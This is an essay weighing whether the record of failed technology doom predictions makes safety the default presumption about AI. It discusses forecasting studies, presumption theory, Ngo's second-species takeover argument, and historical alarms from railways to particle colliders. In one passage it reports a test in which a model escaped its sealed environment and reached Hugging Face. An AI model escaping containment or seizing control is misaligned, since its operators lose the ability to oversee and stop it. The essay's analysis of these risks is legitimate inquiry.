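# Does the record of failed technology doom predictions make safety the default assumption about AI?

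## Two starting points for judging danger from AI

Arguments over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, often depend on who has the burden of proof. Sceptics point out that people predicted disaster from many earlier technologies and were usually wrong, so they assume AI is manageable until someone shows otherwise. Others start from the fact that less capable species or groups tend to lose control when a more capable one arrives, and they want a reason to think that humans would keep control this time. Two people can agree about how AI works and roughly where it is heading and still reach opposite conclusions, because each expects the other to prove their case.

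*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a study from the spring of 2023 in which eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, and by members of the effective altruism movement, so neither group was a random sample. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 started at 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% among the worried participants, and ended at 0.12% and 20%. The debate explained little of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed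 the change to the new attention that policymakers and the public were giving AI risk.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The two groups also had similar expectations of what AI will be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Timing explains some of the gap. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put 30% on at least one of a set of very bad outcomes from AI and the worried group put 40%, but the sceptics spread that risk over the whole period while the worried group concentrated it in this century. The study's definition of existential catastrophe was also narrow. It covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which excluded futures in which people live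 on in large numbers under the control of AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found a disagreement that had little to do with AI itself. Everyone accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary: that AI would kill off humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

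One worried participant called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". A default-success reasoner multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while a default-failure reasoner multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose each reasoner has four independent items to multiply, each with a 50% chance. The first gets about a 6% chance of extinction. The second gets about a 6% chance of survival, and therefore about a 94% chance of extinction. The results differ because each reasoner treats a different outcome as the default, meaning the one that follows if any of their items fails to happen. They would agree if they had a complete map of every possible future, which nobody has.

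### What to assume in the meantime

A default presumption is something one assumes, and may act on, until someone brings enough evidence against it. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) gives the example of a friend who doesn't turn up for coffee. The sensible assumption is that the friend forgot, even though a deliberate snub would look the same to the person waiting.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit set out the logic in a 1983 paper, "On Presumption". Her rule, quoted in *Legal argumentation constitutional interpretation and presumption of constitutionality* (2006), is that given a known fact, p, you are to act as though an unknown one, q, were true until you have sufficient reason to think it false. Here p is the empty chair and q is the forgetting. She called the last part of the rule the "rebuttal clause", and it matters a good deal because it determines who has to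 find evidence. If you think your friend meant to humiliate you, you have to produce the message in which he planned it. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation*, define a presumption by this shift in the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence, from one party in a dialogue to the other.

Presuming q doesn't require thinking that q is probable. A judge may read the file, think the accused is more likely guilty than not, and still have to presume innocence, because the rule concerns how to proceed and which mistake is worse. The presumption can also be one of guilt. Ullmann-Margalit pointed to trials by ordeal and by battle, in which the accused was punished unless he cleared himself.

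Where people know little, their default assumption can decide the probability they report. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die on which one face certainly has a star and three others might. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Someone who assumes the doubtful faces are blank until shown otherwise will put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who assumes they have stars will put it at 4/6. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance, more than randomness, dominates the question of AI risk. If so, much of the gap between 0.12% and 20% may come from what each forecaster assumes about the unknowns.

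A low estimate therefore also doesn't settle who should carry the burden of proof. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one sceptic remarks that a 1% risk is a high risk, and another that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should prompt the same policies as a 25% chance. Someone who agrees could think catastrophe very unlikely and still want AI developers to prove that their systems are safe. But a low estimate can also be used to place the burden on those who predict catastrophe. The *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, compiled by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, includes a reply of this kind to worries about the speed of AI progress. It says that the destruction of humanity is so implausible that anyone who predicts it may owe an unusually high standard of proof.

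In a later passage, excerpted as *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability* (2000), Ullmann-Margalit offered a way to defend a presumption without showing that it is probably true. Writing about a presumption in favour of gathering more knowledge, she said that to defend it is to claim that following it will lead to better results in the long run than following its opposite. That seems the right test for most technologies. Societies make some bad mistakes by readily allowing new machines and lose many benefits by blocking them, and over many cases one can compare the totals. The test fits AI less well, because an existential catastrophe would leave no later successes to set against it. A sceptic can fairly answer that this consideration would count against any technology about which somebody could tell a frightening enough story, and that a presumption against all of those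 would mean giving up a great deal.

### Forecasting from similar cases

Past experience is the other obvious basis for a default assumption, and both sides appeal to it. One way to estimate the outcome of a new case is to assign it to a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and find the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. Psychologists call this taking the outside view. It sets aside the details of the new case at first, while the inside view works from those details, such as the plan, the people and the progress so far.

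The standard illustration is a textbook project from the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year he asked his colleagues how long a finished draft would take, and they all answered between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. The expert had known this all along but had not connected it with his own forecast. The book took eight more years. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes the general fault as a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past.

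This is the reasonable part of the sceptic's position. People who worry about AI have a detailed story about one technology, and taking the outside view means first asking how such stories usually turned out. But Kahneman said the method gives a rough idea of the answer provided one has chosen the reference class properly, and he called the accuracy of the forecast in his own case a fluke. The textbook team plainly belonged with other teams writing curricula, but AI has no such obvious reference class. Participants in the forecasting study raised precedents including Y2K (the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the year 2000) and the rate at which other species died out after humans arrived. Someone who starts from alarms like Y2K will expect very little trouble, while someone who starts from the extinctions will expect a lot.

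Some of the worried participants concluded that base rates don't help here, because AI would change the world too much for the past to be a guide. One of them drew a milder and seemingly better lesson, that nobody should start out extremely confident if different reference classes suggest different starting points.

The starting point matters because it affects what people should conclude from later evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the starting odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the feared outcome is coming than if it is not. Suppose a laboratory result is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming. The median sceptic should then move from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the median worried participant from 20% to about 71%. To reach 50%, the worried participant needs evidence that is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming,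 while the sceptic needs evidence that is about 800 times as likely. Both can therefore reason correctly from the same findings for years and still disagree widely.

### The second-species argument

The worried side's default rests on a comparison between AI and the rise of humans. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the second-species argument, since humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle the broad range of tasks that people can.) Humans dominate other animals, the thought runs, because intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and use advanced technology, and more intelligent AI could come to dominate humans in the same way. Ngo breaks the argument into four premises:

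1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human ones, so that they aim at outcomes people do not want and trade human goals away to get them.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

He claims there is a significant chance that all four hold "without a concerted effort to prevent it". The argument therefore has the form of a presumption, and the qualification states what would rebut it.

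The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the same worry the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, the problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines of substantially greater intelligence. The name refers to gorillas because their prospects now depend on what people decide. The NZ Herald reports that Russell believes people can still avoid the bad outcome, but only by fundamentally changing how they conceive and engineer AI.

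The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). From the single premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, he concludes, "That's scary." He immediately adds that this is "very far from airtight logic", and that AGIs, unlike arriving aliens, would be built by humans. His longer report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), uses the idea that creating far more intelligent agents is playing with fire as a backdrop, then gives a separate argument with six premises.

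The comparison with other species bears most directly on Ngo's fourth premise, that superior intelligence leads to control, but AI Impacts lists some facts that complicate that step. Elephants are much smarter than moths but have not obviously dominated them, and calculators have no power over people despite being better at arithmetic. Human dominance may also owe more to culture, the knowledge that people store and pass on, than to individual intelligence. The comparison is a weaker guide to the second and third premises, because evolution gave humans their ambitions, while engineers will have at least some influence over AI's. Ngo concedes much of this. He is least confident in the second premise, says that his arguments about AI goals may rely too heavily on comparing machines to people, and grants that humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as through intelligence.

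Ngo also separates how likely the argument is to be correct from how seriously to take it, using an analogy from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the century, people might doubt both the message and the aliens' hostility, but they should still put a lot of effort into preparing. Ngo doesn't apply this reasoning to every probability, however small. If the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%, he writes, there would probably be some basic confusion in the concepts to clear up before work on making AI safer could begin. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is in that range, so a worried person and a sceptic can't get around their disagreement about where to start by appealing to the stakes.

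The worried side starts from the presumption from capability gaps, which holds that a much more capable kind of agent will end up in control unless there is reason to think otherwise. The opposing presumption of manageability holds that AI will prove controllable, as earlier feared technologies did, unless someone shows otherwise, so whoever predicts catastrophe carries the burden of proof. AI is a hard case for both because each could apply to it. Companies design, test and sell it as they do aircraft or medicines, and if Ngo's premises hold, it would also be a new and more capable kind of agent. This leaves open which record of past cases should set the default, and how firmly.

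## Stating the sceptic's presumption so that it can be tested

### How sceptics make the argument

Sceptics rarely write out the presumption of manageability as an argument. They usually list things that people once feared and leave the reader to draw the conclusion. The best-known list comes from Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World", a June 2023 essay on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm he co-founded. He wrote that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and gave electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples. His source for the pattern was the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper articles about the dangers of new inventions. According to Daily Maverick, the collection also covers typewriters and air travel, and includes warnings about AI from as early as the 1950s.

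Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used older examples the same month. In a Toronto debate, he and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). LeCun told the audience that Socrates thought writing would make people lose their memories, that the Catholic church feared printing would make it lose control of dogma, and that people once said nobody could breathe on a train going 50 km/h. One of his opponents, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said AI was unlike earlier technologies because it could design better copies of itself. LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers 50 years earlier. The investor Sarah Guo has cited similar fears about technologies from trains to electricity.

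The political scientist John Mueller, in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), takes most of his cases from war. He starts with a British prime minister's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, then turns to later writers who thought nuclear war almost certain. After the Cold War, he says, the alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and now to AI. He also complains that the present alarm can't be proved wrong, because people who put the risk at 10% over the next decade can say they were 90% right if everyone survives. The complaint is fair, but a 10% forecast already treats survival as much more likely than not, so surviving the decade would be only weak evidence against it.

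Andreessen and LeCun use these lists as only part of their case. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He answers the claim that AI will kill everyone by arguing that AI is code that people build, own and control, with no evolved drives and therefore no wish to hurt anyone. LeCun told The Hub before the debate that his main point was that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. Both men use the past alarms to explain why so many people are worried, but use other arguments to show that the worry is mistaken. Anyone who bases a presumption of safety on the record alone therefore relies on it more heavily than either man does.

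### Three claims that need different evidence

Three claims usually travel together in these arguments:

- (a) Alarms are poor evidence of danger.
- (b) Dangerous technologies get managed.
- (c) Extinction almost never happens.

Mueller makes all three claims within a page. He lists failed forecasts, agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, and notes that the predicted catastrophes never came. But any one of these claims could be true while the others are false. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, but you can't tell from its false alarms whether the fire brigade is any good or how often houses burn down.

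The reference class for claim (a) is every warning people have given about a new technology, including the ones that came true. How much an alarm should change your estimate of the danger depends on how often people raise the alarm about dangerous technologies compared with safe ones, which is different from how often alarms are wrong. Suppose 10 out of 100 new technologies are seriously dangerous, and people raise the alarm about 9 of those 10 and 45 of the 90 safe ones. Then 45 of the 54 alarms are false, or about 83%, but hearing an alarm should raise your estimate of the danger from 10% to about 17%.

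An alarm carries no information if people raise it equally often about safe and dangerous technologies. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* comes close to claiming this when it describes fear and panic as a universal pattern "regardless of the underlying technology". If so, the alarm leaves the estimate at its starting value of 10%, so claim (a) at full strength removes a reason to worry but gives no reason for confidence.

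Claim (b) needs a reference class of technologies that really were dangerous, whether or not anyone warned about them. The evidence would be how much harm each one did before people got it under control, how long that took, and whether anyone was still able to fix it after its first failures. LeCun's turbojets belong in this class, as do the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which he told The Hub people gave up because they were too dangerous. Andreessen made the claim an article of faith in a manifesto of October 2023, which Fortune (2023) quotes as declaring that people "will always be the masters of technology". The manifesto also lists successes, which Slow Boring reproduces. They are evidence that technology is useful, but they don't test claim (b), because starvation, darkness, cold, heat, isolation and pandemics are mostly hardships that people suffered long before they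 had the technologies he credits with ending them.

LeCun also made a prediction that can be used to test claim (b). He called language models like ChatGPT's "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. If people abandon unsafe designs, as his argument requires, they should be abandoning these models. The bet runs until June 2028, and for now the leading companies are still building and selling language models.

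A case that supports claim (b) can also be hard to count in favour of claim (a). People can manage a danger only after someone has noticed it and others have believed the warning. If nuclear cars never reached the road because people took the hazards seriously, then the warning was good evidence. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) gives one of the fullest recent versions of the sceptic's argument. He counts the 1970s fear of industrial pollution among the failed prophecies, but he also reports that most wealthy countries mandated remedies during that decade, such as air scrubbers and lined landfills. This supports claim (b), so it can hardly support claim (a) as well. A society that accepted claim (a) and stopped listening to warnings would also get worse at managing dangers.

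People usually support claim (c) by citing past predictions that the world would end. An essay from the Social Science Research Council cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer calls millenarianism, the expectation that the world will soon be totally transformed, a constant of human life. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, cites an archbishop of York who preached around 1014 that the world was nearing its end. Andreessen describes the AI risk movement as a cult in this tradition. Landau-Taylor, though a sceptic himself, thinks medieval prophecy is a poor match because those believers expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas people now fear that machines will destroy civilisation.

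That seems right, since the archbishop's mistake is hardly evidence about software. The years that people have lived with powerful technology are a closer reference class. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* counts seventy such years since the mathematician John von Neumann warned that growing technical power could end in catastrophe. Neither reference class contains a human extinction, but neither could, because no one would be left to count it. Claim (c) is also narrower than the fear it is meant to answer, which includes a permanent loss of control.

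### Why people might raise the alarm anyway

A list of anecdotes isn't enough without a reason to expect that people will raise false alarms, or that they will catch real dangers in time. Landau-Taylor describes a life cycle for doom predictions. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if taken to its extreme, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then describe vividly, on looser assumptions, how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread this scenario without the caveats. The public loses interest if the catastrophe hasn't come after twenty or thirty years, often without anyone having refuted the original argument. He thinks the mistake is always the step from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", and that people accept it because, since the world wars, they have been ready to believe that humanity will destroy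 itself with its own inventions.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, described something similar on a smaller scale in a 2013 law review article on "technopanics", outsized public fears about new media and technologies. He listed causes including nostalgia, the distance between generations and the fact that bad news sells. In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a "Sisyphean cycle" that also involves researchers. A new technology becomes popular with young people, and worried parents and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, and attention shifts to a newer technology before they have settled much.

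If panics end because people get bored or find something new to fear, as these accounts suggest, then sceptics can't conclude from the end of a panic that the technology was safe. Landau-Taylor accepts part of this. He says that each prediction deserves a hearing on its technical merits, and that technology's power to destroy grows over time, so people today are surely closer to the danger than they were in 1918.

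Another reason to discount alarms is that the AI industry may profit from them. In the late summer of 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, writes that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype about AI and help the industry attract the investment it wants. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction can also advertise the technology's power.

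The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, is more careful about motives. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, and that alarm may work as salesmanship whether or not anyone intends it to. He objects more to the deference they received. Hubinger's number seems to him to have no basis, and he argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he adds that society has let the industry set the terms of the debate, so everyone assumes the people who make the technology must know best.

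Andreessen had made a similar argument in 2023 against a different target. He borrowed the economists' distinction between "Baptists", who sincerely want a reform, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it, and he put professional AI safety researchers among the Bootleggers because someone pays them to worry. Such motives are a reason to give a warning less weight, but they aren't evidence of safety. They are also a reason to discount reassurance, since Andreessen's own firm invests in AI. The charge is less convincing against Coxon, who gave up his job, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers.

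The best-developed mechanism for claim (b) is slow diffusion, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, which is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get much out of electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. If AI follows the same course, its effects will spread over decades and people will have time to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, so their view allows for very large effects. In a follow-up guide later that year, they stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

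LeCun expects a gradual process inside the laboratory as well. He told The Hub that engineers will start with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox where they can be turned off, and make them smarter step by step. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), a critical survey of such arguments, includes the related argument that AI will fail in small ways before it fails in fatal ones and that people will learn from the small failures. The survey replies that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how it will fail.

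Slow adoption doesn't protect against a system that causes trouble before anyone has adopted it. Ball discusses an incident in which OpenAI meant to keep a model in a sealed environment during a test, but the model found a way to reach the data platform Hugging Face. Ball reports that Melanie Mitchell blames poor security. She says the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet, and that they could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. On her reading, people know how to prevent this kind of failure, but it happened anyway.

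### What one failed alarm can prove

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander responds to the crudest form of the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Someone had argued online that people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. Alexander calls this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and replies that people have also worried about things that did happen, so one failed alarm proves nothing. Coffee is also a poor example, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them.

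He then tries to repair the argument by suggesting that the coffee story may simply show that a warning can be wrong. That only refutes someone who is completely certain of catastrophe, and few people are.

The argument may be meant to trigger a heuristic by reminding people of other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But people can just as easily remember tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which the public worried about too little and too late. To use the heuristic, a sceptic would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or perhaps ever could. His counterexamples seem to damage claim (b) more than claim (a), though. If few people warned about leaded petrol before it had poisoned a lot of children, that is further evidence that alarms track danger badly, but also that a dangerous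 technology can go unmanaged for a long time.

The last repair treats the coffee story as one sampled data point, a small addition to the other evidence. Its value depends on how the speaker found it. Alexander imagines someone who says that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. You learn a little if that person picked an aspect of war at random, but almost nothing if they went looking for Russian advantages, because Russia was bound to be ahead in at least one of a hundred aspects. The Pessimists Archive looks more like the product of a deliberate search, since its articles are funny because they were wrong. Critics accuse the sceptics who cite it of survivorship bias.

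Alexander admits that his own side makes the same kind of argument. Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But like the coffee argument, it uses one mistaken prediction to cast doubt on another. Either story might make an overconfident person a little less confident, but neither helps estimate a probability.

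### The argument as a set of premises

Andreessen complains that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis and don't explain what would falsify their view. The sceptic's presumption should meet the same standard. To survive Alexander's objection it has to rest on a whole record instead of single cases, and it also needs a reason for thinking that AI belongs in that record. The strongest version goes roughly like this:

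1. People raise alarms about safe technologies almost as readily as about dangerous ones, so an alarm alone should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger.
2. When technologies did prove dangerous, people usually learned this from failures they could recover from, and then controlled the danger through better design, through rules or by giving the technology up.
3. No technology has caused human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, although people have often predicted that one would.
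4. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that made them manageable: people build it deliberately, it improves and spreads gradually enough for them to correct mistakes, and they can stop it.
5. No other record of past cases fits AI at least as well and points to a different outcome.
6. Therefore people should presume that AI is manageable until someone produces sufficient evidence, specific to AI, that it is not.

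Premises 1 to 3 are about history, and someone could in principle check them by counting. Premise 4 applies that history to AI. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for it, while Andreessen mostly asserts it when he says that people own and control AI like any other technology. A sceptic could give up premise 1 and keep the conclusion, because a technology can be manageable even if the alarms about it were justified. Without premise 4, the conclusion doesn't follow, however good the record is. The worried side's comparison with gorillas bears on premise 5.

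To guide action, the presumption would also need a premise about whether it is worse to delay safe AI or to develop dangerous AI. Andreessen has one, since he regards developing AI as a moral obligation and would count delay as a serious harm. Even as a rule about what to expect, the presumption is weaker than many sceptics would like, because evidence that AI systems were escaping their operators' control in ways nobody could correct would count against it. A sceptic couldn't dismiss that evidence by pointing out that people once feared trains.

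## Sorting past alarms by what they predicted and who raised them

Sarah Guo made a version of the sceptic's argument when she said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity was the end of the world. The writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse looked for these people and found plenty of fear about both technologies, but nobody who had explained how either could wipe out humanity. A long record of exaggerated worries about train passengers would be evidence that people panic easily, but much weaker evidence of how often they are wrong when they predict extinction.

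Before counting old alarms, one has to check that they resemble the alarm about AI. It helps to ask how large the predicted harm was, who raised the alarm, how the harm was supposed to happen, and what specialists concluded.

| Alarm | Predicted harm | Who raised it | Mechanism | Specialists' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 19th century | Madness and nervous illness in passengers | Doctors and newspapers | Jolting and speed | No physical injury found |
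| Electricity, 1880s | Deaths from shock | The public and Thomas Edison | High-voltage current | Real but limited danger |
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942 | End of life on Earth | Physicists working on the bomb | Runaway nuclear fusion in the air | Impossible |
| Particle colliders, 1999–2008 | Destruction of the Earth | Mostly outsiders, some of them scientists | Black holes or "strange matter" | No danger |
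| Grey goo, 1986 | Destruction of the biosphere | A leading advocate of nanotechnology | Machines that copy themselves without limit | Disputed, then thought very unlikely by accident |
| AI | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Some leading AI researchers, among others | Systems more capable than people, with conflicting goals | Divided |

### Fears of limited harm

Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the motion and speed of trains injured the brain. They thought many sufferers showed no sign of this "railway madness" until they attacked someone in their carriage. Newspapers spread the idea, and by-laws required "insane persons" to travel separately. Harrington, in *The Neuroses of the Railway*, finds that opponents of the railways commonly saw them as unnatural, and so at odds with the countryside, traditional communities, and the human mind and body.

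Trains did hurt people, though. Davidson notes in *Herbert William Page and the railway spine controversy* that the first passenger journey killed a prominent British politician, and that by the 1850s injured passengers were bringing many lawsuits. Charles Dickens had symptoms of post-traumatic stress after his train derailed at Staplehurst in 1865. Doctors argued over whether such patients had hidden damage to the spine. According to one explanation from the period, quoted in American Heritage, the speed, the sudden stop and the passengers' helplessness harmed their nerves. The American neurologist Francis Dercum later examined the brains and spinal cords of patients who had been ill for years and found nothing wrong. The doctors who suspected spinal damage had been mistaken about the injury, though the patients' illness was real.

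This case partly supports the sceptic, because specialists writing in their own journals were among those who raised the false alarm. But they predicted harm only to some passengers, and a railway company that fully believed them could have responded by fitting better springs to its carriages.

Hastings-Woodhouse thought electricity was more likely to have inspired predictions of the end of the world, but found none. New Yorkers did fear the overhead wires, with reason. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks touched what should have been a low-voltage telegraph line, died at once and hung in the tangle of wires while his body smouldered. The public demanded that the companies bury their cables. Edison, who had invested in direct current, campaigned against the alternating current of his rival George Westinghouse and arranged public electrocutions of dogs and horses to show its danger. Hastings-Woodhouse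 thinks Edison sincerely believed in the danger, but he also stood to gain from fear of a competitor's product.

She also looked at the Large Hadron Collider, Y2K and nuclear power, and concluded that all five alarms fell into two kinds. Either almost nobody expected the end of the world and people feared some smaller harm, or some laypeople expected it and the experts contradicted them. AI fits neither kind, since some of its most prominent researchers are among those giving the warning.

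She chose the cases herself, and there are only five. She is worried about AI, admits that she largely found what she expected, and relied on web searches and a long exchange with the chatbot Claude for the electricity case. She also calls the smaller fears unwarranted, which seems unfair to the New Yorkers who had watched Feeks die. Still, if her main point about trains and electricity is wrong, a sceptic could refute it by finding one serious Victorian argument that railways would exterminate the human race.

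### The colliders

Her example of laypeople disagreeing with experts is the dispute over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Shortly before it started up in 2008, a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN replied that the machine was safe, and eminent physicists agreed. A court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

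*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law article about the dispute, gives a more complicated account. In 1999, Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American*, worried that the RHIC, a new collider on Long Island, might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek, a future Nobel laureate, replied that this wasn't credible, but added that the collider might conceivably produce "strangelets", specks of a hypothetical kind of matter. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert everything it touched until the whole planet was a dense ball about a hundred metres across. Although Wilczek, a specialist, was trying to be reassuring and called such a disaster implausible, his reply gave newspapers their story.

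The laboratory asked Wilczek and three colleagues to investigate. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* ruled out the danger on theoretical grounds and added that the Moon has survived billions of years of similar collisions on its surface, caused by fast particles from space called cosmic rays. Another team, from CERN, concluded that the RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. A Cambridge physicist later found serious mathematical errors in both papers that made the risk look smaller than their own arguments allowed.

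The argument that black holes posed no danger also had to be revised. In 1999 Wilczek's group had called a collider powerful enough to pose this danger a pipe dream. Two years later, other physicists calculated that the LHC might make a black hole every second if space has hidden extra dimensions. In its next safety study, in 2003, CERN argued that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but nobody has observed. Then William Unruh, who had helped to establish that theory, co-wrote a paper calling it an open question whether real black holes radiate. Unruh said that critics of the LHC had misread him and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. But CERN now wanted a safety argument that didn't depend on evaporation.

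*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) used cosmic rays as evidence. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth since it formed, equivalent to running the LHC's whole programme about a hundred thousand times. However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the planet, whereas the LHC's beams meet head-on and could leave a slow one behind. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked for objects dense enough to stop even the fast ones. They chose eight white dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars, which had survived long enough to show that such black holes either don't form or do no harm.

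Johnson reports that no particle physicist publicly called the LHC unsafe, so Hastings-Woodhouse is right about the balance of expert opinion. But some of the critics were established scientists. Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory with more than 300 papers, calculated that the world might end a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions. The LHC came close to its design energy in 2015. Francesco Calogero, a physicist who accepted the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, dismissed the black hole risk but complained that colleagues discussing strangelets cared more about public relations than about candour.

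### The atmosphere

The fear that an atomic bomb would set fire to the air isn't on Hastings-Woodhouse's list and fits neither of her two kinds. The people who raised it were designing the bomb. Edward Teller brought it up at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). He suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that might heat more air until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the project's Los Alamos laboratory, took this seriously enough to take a train to Michigan to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared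 He Might Blow Up the World*.

Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the full argument in a 1946 report, LA-602. Nuclear burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy mainly as X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The report's "safety factor" is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of production. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

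Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report deliberately assumed rates that would exaggerate the danger. Even so, the factor stayed above 1, although the margin shrank as the temperature rose. LA-602 concluded that a spreading reaction was unlikely but called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to make the measurements and found that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

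The United States had first tested the bomb long before then, in July 1945, when the physicists had Bethe's estimates and early calculations but no measured fusion rates.

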